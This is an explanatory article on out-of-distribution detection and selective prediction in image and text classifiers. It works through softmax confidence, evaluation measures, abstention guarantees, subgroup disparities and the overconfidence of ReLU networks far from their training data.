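# Out-of-distribution detection and selective prediction as defenses against unknown unknowns

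## What it means for a model to flag what it cannot handle

An image classifier assigns each photograph one label from a fixed list. If the labels are cat, dog and horse, and someone uploads a picture of a teacup, the classifier still outputs one of those three, along with a number that users read as its confidence. Bendale (2016) traced this behavior to the closed-set nature of deep networks, which have to pick a class from the list and sometimes do so with high confidence even for images that no person would place in any of those classes.

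Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is a family of methods for detecting inputs that differ from a model's training data. Selective prediction is the broader practice of answering some inputs and abstaining on the rest, for whatever reason. Both are meant to let a system decline, ask a person or stop. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, gives the example of a driving system that should hand control to the driver when it meets a scene unlike any in its training data.

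Most of these methods use numbers that the classifier already computes. The network first turns the pixels into a long list of numbers, called features, that describe the picture. Its last layer combines the features into one raw score per class, called a logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. With logits of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for horse, the probability of cat is e² / (e² + e¹ + e⁰) = 7.39 / 11.11, or about 0.67; dog gets 0.24 and horse 0.09. The largest probability, here 0.67, is called the maximum softmax probability (MSP) and is the usual measure of confidence.

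Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of −8, −9 and −10 produce the same three probabilities as logits of 3, 2 and 1. A classifier can therefore label a teacup "cat" as confidently as it labels a mediocre picture of a cat, even if the teacup scores badly on every class. The probabilities must add up to one across the listed classes, so the classifier cannot assign any probability to "none of these".

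A classifier is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.8 are right. Developers measure calibration on data that resembles the training set. They rely on the i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) assumption that every test input is drawn independently from the same distribution as the training data. Inputs that fit this assumption are familiar, or in-distribution (ID), and inputs from a different distribution are novel, or out-of-distribution (OOD). A calibrated confidence of 0.8 is good evidence that the classifier is right about a familiar input, but it provides no evidence about a novel one.

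### Two meanings of "unknown unknown"

Donald Rumsfeld, the American defense secretary, made the phrase "unknown unknowns" famous, and machine-learning researchers have borrowed it for two different things.

In one usage, an unknown unknown is an error a model makes with high confidence. *Beat the Machine*, a 2011 workshop paper by Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, studies classifiers that screen web pages so that advertisers can keep their ads away from hate speech. Errors made with low confidence are known unknowns, which a reviewer can find by checking the pages on which the classifier is unsure. Confident errors are much harder to find. Hate speech makes up less than 0.1% of web pages. If a classifier is right 95% of the time on both hateful and harmless pages, a reviewer who samples at random has to read about 20,000 pages, 20 of them hateful, to find one hateful page that the classifier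 labeled harmless.

Attenberg and colleagues paid online workers to find pages that a classifier got wrong, with a bonus of up to 50 cents a page that rose with the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer. For the hate-speech classifier, 27% of the pages workers submitted were real errors, compared with 9% of the pages in the standard check, a random sample spread evenly over the range of confidence scores. In a quarter of the errors the workers found, the classifier had rated an objectionable page harmless with 100% confidence. Because the workers were motivated to search for errors, these figures don't measure how often confident errors occur in ordinary use. They do show that there were many such errors among pages that the standard check rarely sampled.

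*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard illustration of how such errors arise. In its example, a training set contains black dogs, white cats and brown cats. Color alone separates the two classes, so a model can learn color and ignore noses and whiskers. It will then label a white dog "cat" with high confidence. The model makes the same mistake on every white dog, and Lakkaraju and colleagues built a search method that uses this regularity. The method sorts confident predictions into groups with similar features, then uses a limited number of human labels mostly on the groups where errors turn up. They point out that no algorithm could beat blind search if the errors were scattered at random or if the recorded features did not distinguish them.

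The second of those conditions can easily fail. *Do Not Trust a Model Because It is Confident* (Galici, Käser and colleagues, 2023) describes an imaginary student in a mathematics course whose teachers use a model to decide who needs help. Most students in the model's training data had a strong background in mathematics, and those who spent little time on the course videos tended to pass. This student spends little time on the videos because the material is too hard. The model confidently predicts a pass, the teachers leave the student alone, and the student fails. The input doesn't include prior knowledge, so this student's record looks just like that of a student who will do well, and a detector that uses the same record can't tell them apart.

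The other usage concerns classes. Scheirer and colleagues, who formalized recognition with an incomplete list of classes, sorted classes by what information a developer has about them at training time. *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (Geng, Huang and Chen, 2018) extended the scheme to four categories. Known known classes have labeled examples. Known unknown classes are labeled negatives, such as pictures of empty backgrounds. Unknown known classes have no examples, but the developer has some description of them, such as a note about a zebra's stripes for a model trained on horses. Unknown unknown classes, which nobody anticipated, have neither examples nor a description.

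Papers use these terms inconsistently. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) applies "unknown known" to test pictures of the ordinary known classes, which is not what Geng and colleagues mean by it. *A Wholistic View of Continual Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) merges the two usages of "unknown unknown" and defines it as an unseen input, from an unexplored distribution or class, for which the prediction is generally overconfident and false. This definition leaves out cases that fit only one of the usages. The white dog is a confident error on a known class, while a teacup labeled "cat" at a confidence of 0.35 comes from an unanticipated class, but the low confidence signals that the label may be wrong. From here on, "unknown unknown" by itself means a confident error, and "unknown unknown class" means a class nobody anticipated.

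### Foreign inputs and wrong answers

A monitor added to a classifier can be designed to detect inputs that are foreign to the training data or inputs that the classifier will get wrong. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) formalizes the difference. It defines a model's scope as the set of inputs on which the model's output equals the true label. A perfect error monitor rejects exactly the inputs outside this scope, and the paper calls the attempt to build one out-of-model-scope detection. A perfect OOD monitor rejects everything outside the familiar domain, including inputs the model would have classified correctly. Using a different network changes the scope but not the familiar domain.

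In one experiment, researchers brightened test images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color photographs in ten classes. The network's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% at brightness factors of two, three and four. Yet it still classified one cat correctly at the strongest setting, and it misclassified an unaltered frog. Even an ideal out-of-distribution detector would reject the correct answer about the cat, making the system less available, and accept the wrong answer about the frog, making it less safe.

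The brightness series also shows how arbitrary the boundary of the familiar domain is. At a brightness factor of two, the network still gets four in five pictures right, and nothing about the pictures determines whether they are now out of distribution.

Guérin and colleagues then tested six monitors with two network designs on 27 sets of altered or novel images. They concluded that very good OOD results can give a false impression of safety, and that ranking monitors by OOD performance does not identify the best error detector. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a later applied paper on camera-based landing, also distinguishes the two tasks, treating OOD detection as at best a rough proxy for catching a model's errors.

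Asking whether an input is foreign still has some merit. When an input belongs to an unknown class, every label the model can give is wrong, so the model cannot label a foreign input correctly, as it did with the bleached cat. Guérin and colleagues grant this, though the frog remains a problem. Yang and colleagues add that some developers do not want a model to generalize. In medical imaging, a hospital may prefer a system that refuses any scan unlike its training scans, including those it would have read correctly. A correct answer outside the tested range may be luck, and nobody has measured how often the model would be right there.

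*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that detectors based on a classifier's features or logits measure whether an input produces unusual features or an unconfident prediction, which is not the same as whether it comes from a different distribution. If the features do not separate novel inputs from familiar ones, some error remains whatever threshold the detector uses. For example, a network that sorts animals by color alone gives a white dog much the same features as a white cat, so a detector that looks for unusual features finds none.

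### Kinds of novelty, and the tasks named after them

Inputs can depart from the training data in two ways. In a semantic shift, a new kind of thing appears, such as a donkey in front of the classifier of cats, dogs and horses. In a covariate shift, a known kind of thing looks different, such as a dog in fog or a horse in a pencil sketch. A covariate shift changes the input distribution P(X) but not the set of labels, while a semantic shift changes both the label distribution P(Y) and P(X). Most developers want the model to label the dog in fog "dog" and decline to label the donkey. For this reason, work on detection concentrates on semantic shift, and flagging covariate shift remains controversial, as Yang and colleagues report.

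Novel inputs also vary in their distance from the training classes. For this classifier, a donkey is near novelty and a teacup is far novelty. Near novelty is harder to detect because a classifier learns to tell its own classes apart but is not trained to recognize where they end. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues that such models conflate uncertainty about which label applies with uncertainty about whether the input belongs to the training distribution. For example, a confidence of 0.55 can come from a blurred image that might be a cat or a dog, or from an image of a fox.

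Several research communities work on these problems under different names, and the survey by Yang and colleagues sorts them out. The ten handwritten digits of MNIST, an old test collection, can stand in for most of the differences:

- Anomaly detection treats everything normal as a single group, say all the 3s, and looks for departures from it. Depending on the application these are other digits or damaged and forged 3s.
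- Novelty detection looks only for new kinds of thing. With the digits 0 to 5 in training, the detector has to pick out 6 to 9, and need not tell a 2 from a 4.
- Open-set recognition has to do both: name the six known digits correctly and reject the other four.
- OOD detection, for classifiers, sets the same problem as open-set recognition. By custom its novel inputs come from a separate collection, such as photographs of house numbers set against CIFAR-10, and its methods may use extra training data that open-set researchers avoid.

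Classification with a reject option, the older relative of selective prediction, falls outside this list. Geng and colleagues stress that it keeps the closed-world assumption that every input belongs to a known class, and that the system declines inputs whose class it might confuse with another.

### Scores, thresholds and the two usual measures

A detector nearly always reduces each input to one number, the score, and flags the input if the score falls on the wrong side of a threshold. The score can be the MSP or the distance between an input's features and those of the training pictures. As an example, ten imaginary photographs given to the classifier of cats, dogs and horses can be ranked by their MSP.

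| Photograph | Origin | Score | Label given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabby cat | familiar | 0.99 | cat |
| Black dog | familiar | 0.97 | dog |
| Donkey | novel | 0.95 | horse (wrong) |
| Long-haired dog | familiar | 0.93 | cat (wrong) |
| Gray horse | familiar | 0.88 | horse |
| Fox | novel | 0.72 | dog (wrong) |
| Dog half behind a sofa | familiar | 0.61 | dog |
| Raccoon | novel | 0.58 | cat (wrong) |
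| House number | novel | 0.46 | horse (wrong) |
| Teacup | novel | 0.35 | cat (wrong) |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input scores higher than a randomly chosen novel one. Five familiar and five novel photographs make 25 pairs. The tabby and the black dog each outscore all five novel pictures. The long-haired dog and the gray horse each outscore four, all but the donkey, and the half-hidden dog outscores three. That makes 21 of 25 pairs, an AUROC of 0.84. A detector that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. AUROC is convenient for comparing detectors because it doesn't depend on a threshold, but it is of limited help to someone running a detector, who has to choose one.

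FPR@95 is the share of novel inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs. Lower is better. With only five familiar photographs, reaching 95% means accepting all five, so the threshold drops to 0.61. The donkey and the fox score at least that much, so the detector accepts two of the five novel photographs, and FPR@95 is 40%. The measure depends heavily on the lowest familiar scores. If the half-hidden dog had scored 0.34, the threshold would have had to fall below the teacup's score, and FPR@95 would have risen to 100%, while AUROC would have fallen only to 0.72.

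FPR stands for false positive rate. The familiar inputs are the "positives" here, so a false positive is a novel input that the detector let through, not a false alarm as in most fields. Some papers use the opposite convention. Guérin and colleagues, for example, use "false positives" for valid inputs that a monitor rejected.

Neither measure uses the last column. The long-haired dog, labeled a cat with a score of 0.93, is an unknown unknown, yet both AUROC and FPR@95 improve when the detector scores it high, because the photograph counts as familiar. We can instead measure how well the same scores separate correct answers from wrong ones. The four correct answers and six wrong ones make 24 pairs, and the correct answer has the higher score in 19 of them, which gives an AUROC of 0.79 for detecting errors, compared with 0.84 for detecting novelty.

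Neither measure depends on how often novel inputs occur, but in use that frequency determines how many false alarms a reviewer must check for each novel input found. Suppose 10,000 photographs arrive and ten are novel. A detector with an FPR@95 of 40%, set to accept 95% of familiar photographs, catches about six of the ten. It also flags 5% of the 9,990 familiar photographs, roughly 500, so the reviewer checks more than eighty false alarms for each novel photograph found.

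## An image classifier that declines the cases it would get wrong

A classifier that reports its confidence needs no extra components to abstain. The system can withhold every answer whose confidence falls below a set minimum. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, added a guarantee on the error rate of the remaining answers. They used ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, and counted an answer as right if the true class was among the network's five highest-scoring ones (the "top-5" measure). With a ResNet-50 network, their procedure guaranteed an error rate of at most 2%, with 99.9% probability, and still answered 59.35% of the test images. The measured error rate on those answers was 1.89%.

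Under the stricter top-1 measure, where only the highest-scoring class counts, the network answered 26% of the images at the same 2% error target, 49% at a 5% target, and 65% at a 10% target. These figures are dated because later networks are far more accurate, and a more accurate network can usually answer more images at the same error rate. But the procedure works with any classifier, and its guarantee still depends on the same conditions.

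### Chow's rule

Geifman and El-Yaniv trace the reject option to a 1957 paper by C. K. Chow on machines that read printed characters. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) cites Chow's 1970 paper among the early work that characterized the best abstention rule for a model with correct probabilities.

Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a right answer has a loss of 0, and an abstention has a loss of d. If the top class has probability p, answering with it has an expected loss of 1 − p, the probability that it is wrong. Any other class is at least as likely to be wrong, so the system only has to compare the top class with abstaining. Answering has no greater expected loss than abstaining when 1 − p ≤ d, so the rule is to answer when p ≥ 1 − d and abstain otherwise.

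Suppose having a person check a photograph is a tenth as bad as making an error. Then d is 0.1, the threshold is 0.9, and a picture that the classifier labels "cat" with probability 0.67 goes to the person. If abstaining is more than two thirds as bad as an error, a classifier with three classes should never abstain, because its top class always has a probability of at least one third.

The rule requires a penalty for abstaining and the true probability p, which developers often lack. Geifman and El-Yaniv ask the reader to imagine setting the penalties for an autopilot that disengages itself, and they let the user choose an error rate instead. If a classifier labels a donkey "horse" with a confidence of 0.95 and the rule uses that confidence as p, the expected loss from answering is 0.05, but the actual loss is 1.

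### The risk–coverage curve

A developer who hasn't set a penalty for abstaining can still compare thresholds by their coverage and selective risk. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Plotting risk against coverage for all thresholds gives the risk–coverage curve. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), a paper on abstention in language models, credits El-Yaniv and Wiener with establishing this framework in 2010.

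The ten imaginary photographs from the previous section give a small risk-coverage curve. The last column shows the lowest risk any score could reach at the same coverage, by ranking the four correct answers ahead of the six wrong ones.

| Threshold | Answered | Wrong | Coverage | Selective risk | Lowest possible risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 2 | 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.93 | 4 | 2 | 40% | 50% | 0% |
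| 0.88 | 5 | 2 | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| 0.61 | 7 | 3 | 70% | 43% | 43% |
| 0.35 | 10 | 6 | 100% | 60% | 60% |

Raising the threshold usually lowers the risk, but not always. Here, raising it from 0.88 to 0.93 discards a correct answer about a gray horse and keeps two confident errors, so the risk goes up.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, call the difference between the last two columns the selective classification gap. They attribute it to five sources: inputs that are ambiguous even for the best possible classifier, networks too limited to learn the right rule, scores that rank inputs in the wrong order, noise from a finite sample, and a remainder that covers imperfect training and changes in the data.

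Their most practical finding is that temperature scaling, the usual calibration method, does little to improve abstention, though many developers expect calibration to help. Temperature scaling divides all logits by a constant. This can lower a confidence of 0.95 to a more accurate 0.85, but it rarely changes which of two inputs has the higher score, so at a given coverage the system answers nearly the same inputs as before and makes nearly the same errors. Rabanser and Papernot got meaningful improvements in the ordering only from methods that used richer information, such as the network's features.

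### How the guarantee works

A risk–coverage curve describes one sample of labeled images. A threshold that gives 2% error on that sample may give 3% on the next, especially if the developer picked it because it looked good on the first. Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm, Selection with Guaranteed Risk, deals with both problems. It takes a target error rate and a number δ, the probability of missing that target that the user will tolerate.

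1. Run the finished classifier on m labeled images that it did not see in training, and sort them by a confidence score. Geifman and El-Yaniv used the maximum softmax probability, which they call softmax response.
2. Take the confidence of the image in the middle of the list as a candidate threshold. Count the n images at or above it and the e errors among them.
3. Compute an upper bound b on the true error rate at that threshold.
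4. If b is below the target, try a lower threshold, halfway down the remaining list. If not, try a higher one. Repeat about log₂ m times, which for 25,000 images means 15 candidates.

The bound in step 3 comes from the binomial distribution. If the true error rate were b, the probability of e or fewer errors among n accepted images would be the sum, for j from 0 to e, of C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j images out of n. The algorithm finds the b that makes this sum equal to δ divided by the number of candidates. At any higher error rate, e or fewer errors would be even less likely.

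Because δ is divided equally among the k candidates, each bound fails with a probability of at most δ/k, and the chance that any of them fails is at most δ. The user can therefore keep whichever threshold the search ends on. Because risk does not always fall as the threshold rises, the search can miss a lower threshold that would also have passed. This reduces coverage but leaves the bounds valid. Geifman and El-Yaniv also warn that with a very poor confidence score, the final bound may be far from the target. The algorithm reports that bound along with the threshold.

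With no errors, the sum has a single term, (1 − b)ⁿ. Suppose a classifier accepts 1,000 validation images and gets every one right. For a single threshold fixed in advance and 95% confidence, the equation is (1 − b)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives a bound b of about 0.3%. If a search had tried ten thresholds, each would get 0.5% instead of 5%, and the bound would rise to 0.53%.

The published ImageNet figures do not quite fit this recipe. The chosen threshold accepted 59.38% of the roughly 25,000 images used for fitting, or about 14,800, and the classifier got about 270 of those wrong (1.81%). If the true error rate were exactly 2%, a sample with this few errors would occur about one time in twenty. With δ at 0.001 and 15 candidates, the recipe allows a probability of only one in 15,000, and the formula gives a bound of about 2.3%, whereas Geifman and El-Yaniv report 2.0%. The error on the separate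 test images was still below 2%, so the classifier performed roughly as they claimed, but these figures do not support a confidence of 99.9%. A correct bound of 2% would have needed a higher threshold, which would have reduced coverage, probably by a few percentage points.

### Inputs the bound never covered

The proof relies on the i.i.d. assumption, so the validation images have to come from the same distribution as the images in use. If the classifier with no errors in 1,000 is used where 2% of the inputs it accepts are novel, belonging to none of its classes, it will get all of those wrong. Its error rate will then be at least 2%, almost seven times the bound of 0.3%. The bound still applies to the other 98% of accepted inputs, but the validation set contained no data for estimating the errors from novel ones.

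A small share of novel inputs is enough to reach that point. If 3% of arriving images are novel, and the threshold accepts 40% of them and 60% of the familiar ones, novel images make up 2% of those the system classifies. Conformal methods also derive their guarantees from a held-out calibration set and need a similar assumption about the data.

*Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) measured how much worse a confidence threshold works when a model receives both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The researchers trained BERT, an early language model, to find answers in passages from SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia text. They tested it on half SQuAD questions and half questions from one of five other collections, such as trivia or news. The model answered 81% of SQuAD questions correctly and between 18% and 48% of the others, depending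 on the collection.

To keep 80% of its answers correct, the system could answer only 48.2% of the mixed questions when it used softmax confidence. With a perfect ranking of the same model's answers, it could have answered 74.9%. At a required accuracy of 90%, the two figures were 21.1% and 66.6%.

Confidence was lower on average for foreign questions, but not by enough. At a confidence of 0.6, the model was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD questions and 45% of the time on foreign ones, and a single threshold treats these answers alike. When Kamath and colleagues tested on only familiar or only foreign questions, softmax confidence did about as well as their more elaborate method. It fell behind when the two were mixed, because the same confidence then corresponded to two different accuracies.

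As a remedy, they trained a second, small model to predict whether the first had answered correctly. Its inputs were the five highest softmax probabilities, the length of the answer and the length of the passage. They trained it on questions from SQuAD and one foreign collection, then tested it on a different foreign collection. Coverage at 80% accuracy rose to 56.1%. Much of the gain did not depend on foreign examples, since a version trained on SQuAD alone reached 53.7%. Removing passage length from the inputs lowered coverage to 51.7%. Kamath and colleagues suggest that longer passages contain more wrong answers to choose from, and that length is also a rough clue to a question's source because it differs between collections.

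Some of the answers counted as errors in this experiment were acceptable. Kamath and colleagues read 100 confident mistakes from one pair of collections and found that 62 were valid alternative answers or slightly different stretches of the right text. In another pair the figure was 34. The true accuracy was therefore higher than the measured accuracy, so the exact coverage figures are less certain than the ranking of the methods.

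The model can get a foreign question right, unlike an image of an unknown class. In most collections it answered 40% to 50% of the foreign questions correctly, so abstaining on all of them would have been too cautious.

### Who gets the remaining errors

The guarantee also applies only to the average error rate over all accepted inputs. A classifier can meet a 2% target while most of its errors fall on one small group of people, and Jones and colleagues found that abstention can make this imbalance worse.

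They studied five datasets in which a misleading cue usually accompanies the right answer. In one, the task is to detect fluid around the lung in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest tube, so a network can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then fails on patients who have the fluid but no tube. These patients matter most clinically because they may not have been diagnosed or treated yet.

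On all five collections, average accuracy rose as the system abstained more, but accuracy for the worst-served group often didn't improve as much. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs where the task was to recognize hair color, that group's accuracy fell as abstention increased. In the X-ray collection and two others, it moved up and down without improving much. In the fifth collection, MultiNLI, the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Reducing coverage from 100% to 50% raised the worst group's accuracy on that task from 65% to 75%, and the next-worst group's from 77% to 95%.

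Two imaginary groups of 100 people show how this can happen under a single threshold.

| | Confident and right | Hesitant and right | Hesitant and wrong | Confident and wrong | Accuracy with no abstention | Accuracy after dropping hesitant answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 30 | 30 | 30 | 10 | 60% | 75% |
| Group B | 10 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 40% | 25% |

Abstention removes the low-confidence answers and keeps the confident ones, most of which are wrong in group B. Jones and colleagues proved a general version of this using each answer's margin, which is its confidence if the answer is right and minus its confidence if it is wrong. Suppose the margins in a group follow a symmetric distribution that meets a condition on its shape, as the bell curve does. Raising the threshold then steadily improves the group's accuracy if it was at least 50% before any abstention, and steadily lowers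 it otherwise.

Groups that start above 50% can lose ground too, as in MultiNLI. Jones and colleagues compared each classifier with an imaginary one that gives the same numbers of right and wrong answers but distributes them without regard to group. The real classifiers did substantially worse on the worst group.

Group DRO, a training method that minimizes the loss of whichever group is doing worst, largely closed the accuracy gaps between groups at full coverage. Abstention then improved every group's accuracy. The method needs a group label for each training example, and developers can only label groups that someone has already noticed. Without a label for white dogs, for example, group DRO cannot prioritize them, and a color-based classifier will keep misclassifying them as cats with high confidence.

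### Learning when to abstain

Geifman and El-Yaniv left the classifier unchanged and asked in their conclusion whether training it together with the selection rule would work better. They tried this in 2019 with SelectiveNet, which *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) calls the first work to pursue selective classification by changing the network's architecture. SelectiveNet has an additional output that determines whether the network answers. Deep Gamblers, also from 2019, adds an abstention option to the ordinary classes. Both achieved lower error than a plain network with a softmax threshold.

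Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Better Selective Classification*, found that the new selection mechanisms were not responsible for the gains. They kept the specially trained networks, ignored the outputs meant for abstention, and ranked inputs by the ordinary classification scores. Results improved at every coverage and on every dataset they tried. They argue that the special training produces a classifier that generalizes better and therefore makes fewer errors at any coverage.

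Later work supports this reading. *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026) again reports that SelectiveNet does better when softmax confidence does the selecting, and that the abstention output of Deep Gamblers tends to overfit at low coverage. Its own method uses softmax confidence to guide training. *Confidence-aware Contrastive Learning for Selective Classification* (2024) also changes the training and reports significantly lower selective risk than a plain softmax threshold in all 14 comparisons on two datasets. Training with abstention in mind therefore helps, but the gain seems to come mostly from better answers, and a simple threshold is enough to obtain it.

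The same question has come up for language models, with similar results so far. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches at equal coverage and found that models trained to abstain did better mainly because they answered better. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) reports a partial counterexample. A model trained to decide whether to solve or delegate a mathematics problem reached 0.80 on a measure where 1 is perfect, while the best untrained confidence score reached 0.78.

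### Softmax confidence against specialized scores

*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) calls the softmax threshold the most popular technique of its kind. The main alternatives are scores from neighboring fields. For years each field tested its own methods separately, with selective prediction researchers using familiar images and OOD detection researchers using new classes. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) compared the methods on the same tests, which covered familiar images, corrupted images, unseen varieties of known classes, and new classes.

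Their main measure was the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), which is the selective risk averaged over all thresholds. A classifier can lower its AURC, which is better, by making fewer errors or by assigning lower confidence to the errors that remain. This measure settled an earlier dispute about ConfidNet, a method that learns to predict the probability of the true class. ConfidNet ranked errors better than a softmax baseline on CIFAR-10, but the baseline had the lower AURC because it averaged several runs of the network, which made the classifier itself more accurate.

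None of the published methods beat softmax confidence across the whole range of tests. The comparison covers methods available in 2022 and mostly small networks, so it doesn't rule out a later method that does. It also shows that several methods were well regarded because of results on a narrow set of images.

The averaging baseline uses Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a network repeatedly on one input with random parts switched off. Geifman and El-Yaniv, who measured uncertainty by the variance between runs, had dismissed dropout for ImageNet, where it gave more than 20% top-1 error at 60% coverage, compared with 10% for plain softmax. Kamath and colleagues later compared the variance with the average probability on the same 30 runs. Their system could answer 24.5% of questions at 80% accuracy using the variance, and 57.5% using the average probability. The poor 2017 result may therefore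 be due more to the use of variance than to dropout itself.

*How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) reports that softmax confidence is a very poor guide to which predictions are wrong for some of the most accurate ImageNet classifiers. One possible cause is label smoothing, a training technique that gives the correct class, such as "cat", slightly less than full probability and spreads the rest over the other classes. *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (2024) shows that label smoothing makes abstention less effective.

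Jaeger and colleagues found a more mundane cause in computer arithmetic. Very confident networks produce probabilities so close to 1 that the computer rounds them to exactly 1, so those inputs can no longer be ranked by confidence. For a vision transformer (a newer type of image network) on CIFAR-10, switching from the usual 32-bit precision to 64-bit raised the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones from 0.86 to 0.95, with no change to the network. Storing the numbers in 16 bits to save disk space would have lowered it to 0.69.

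Scores designed for OOD detection did best on images plainly foreign to the training set and lost most of their advantage elsewhere. One such score, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training classes. Jaeger and colleagues applied it to a vision transformer for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. On familiar test images, the average selective risk was 2.1% with the distance and 1.4% with softmax confidence. On unseen varieties of known broad classes, it was 15.8% and 7.0%. The distance did better when the new classes came from CIFAR-10 (21.9% against 23.8%) or TinyImageNet (22.2% against 25.5%), but slightly worse on photographs of house numbers (47.0% against 45.6%).

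## Classifiers that grow more certain far from their training data

Softmax confidence, or maximum softmax probability (MSP), can also be used to flag inputs unlike the training data. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed this as a simple detector to compare later methods against. They trained ordinary classifiers on images and text, ran each one on its own test set and on inputs from other sources, and measured how well MSP separated the two groups.

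| Classifier trained on | Novel inputs | AUROC | Mean confidence on novel inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Photographs of scenes | 0.95 | 72% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | Photographs of scenes | 0.91 | 56% |
| MNIST digits | Other handwritten characters | 0.96 | 86% |
| MNIST digits | Printed characters | 0.85 | 92% |
| MNIST digits | Random noise | 0.90 | 91% |
| Newspaper text (parts of speech) | Blog posts | 0.61 | 93% |

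The digit classifier had an average confidence of 91% on random noise, so its confidence can't be read as the probability that it is right. A confidence threshold still detects unfamiliar inputs in most of these tests because it depends only on how the inputs rank. Real digits usually score even higher than noise, so a high enough threshold separates many of them from it. The method did little better than chance on the blog posts, which are close in style to newspaper text.

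### Pictures that nobody would recognize

The ranking fails if the network is as confident about a novel input as about a familiar one. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for pictures that would produce such high confidence. Their program stored the highest-confidence picture found so far for each class. At each step it altered a stored picture at random and ran the result through the network. If the network's confidence in any class was higher than for that class's stored picture, the new picture replaced it.

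The program altered pictures either by changing individual pixels, which produced something like television static, or by changing a small formula that computes each pixel's color from its position, which produced regular patterns. In fewer than 50 generations of pixel changes, it produced pictures for every digit that a digit classifier labeled as that digit with 99.99% confidence, though they look nothing like digits.

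AlexNet, a network trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 generations, its median confidence was about 22%, although it reached at least 99% for 45 classes. With patterns, the median was 88% after only 5,000 generations, about the same as its confidence on real photographs.

Many of the patterns contained a distinctive feature of the class they were assigned to. The "starfish" picture had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. A classifier only has to learn what sets its classes apart, so one such feature can be enough. Nguyen and colleagues also offer a geometric explanation. A classifier divides the whole space of possible pictures among its classes, including the enormous part with no training examples. A picture can therefore be far from the boundary of the "starfish" region and also far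 from any picture of a real starfish.

"Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled" reports an attempt to fix classifiers by retraining them with fooling images, which are unrecognizable to people but classified with high confidence, as an extra class. Fifteen rounds of retraining did not protect the digit classifier, because the search found new fooling images every time. On ImageNet, one round cut the median confidence on new fooling images from 88% to 12%. When the predictions of three different networks were averaged, the search still found fooling images with at least 90% confidence for 231 classes.

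These pictures are unknown unknowns that a program went looking for, so they don't show how often a network would meet one by accident.

### Why confidence tends to one

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that ReLU networks, a very common kind of network, make high-confidence predictions on some inputs far from the training data in almost every direction. A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. The proof covers networks that combine ReLUs with ordinary fully connected, convolutional, pooling and residual layers.

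1. For any given input, some units output zero and the rest pass their number on. As long as that pattern stays the same, the network only multiplies by constants and adds constants, so its logits have the form f(x) = Vx + a, where V has one row per class. This is called an affine function. Each pattern applies in one flat-sided region of the input space, and a network with finitely many units has finitely many regions.
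2. Take an input x and move outward along the ray αx, with α increasing. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one can never return to it. Since there are only finitely many, the ray must eventually enter a region that it never leaves.
3. In that last region, the gap between the logits of classes k and l is α(vₖ − vₗ)·x + (aₖ − aₗ), where vₖ is the row of V for class k. The first term grows in proportion to α and the second is fixed. The class with the largest v·x therefore pulls ahead of all the others without limit, and its softmax probability tends to 1.

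The theorem's only condition is that no region gives two classes identical rows in V. Hein and colleagues find it hardly imaginable that a normally trained network would violate this. The word "almost" allows for exceptions in the rare directions where two classes tie exactly.

Suppose there are two classes, x already lies in the last region, and the fixed term is zero. A gap of 0.5 at x gives a confidence of 1 / (1 + e^−0.5), or 0.62. At ten times the distance, the gap is 5 and the confidence is 0.993. At twenty times the distance, the gap is 10 and the confidence is 0.99995.

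Radial basis function (RBF) networks don't grow more certain far from their training data. Each logit is a weighted sum of bumps centered on the training examples, and each bump fades quickly with distance. Far from all the examples, every logit is close to zero, so each of the K classes gets a probability of about 1/K. Hein and colleagues proved this too, and concluded that the architecture of ReLU networks causes their growing certainty.

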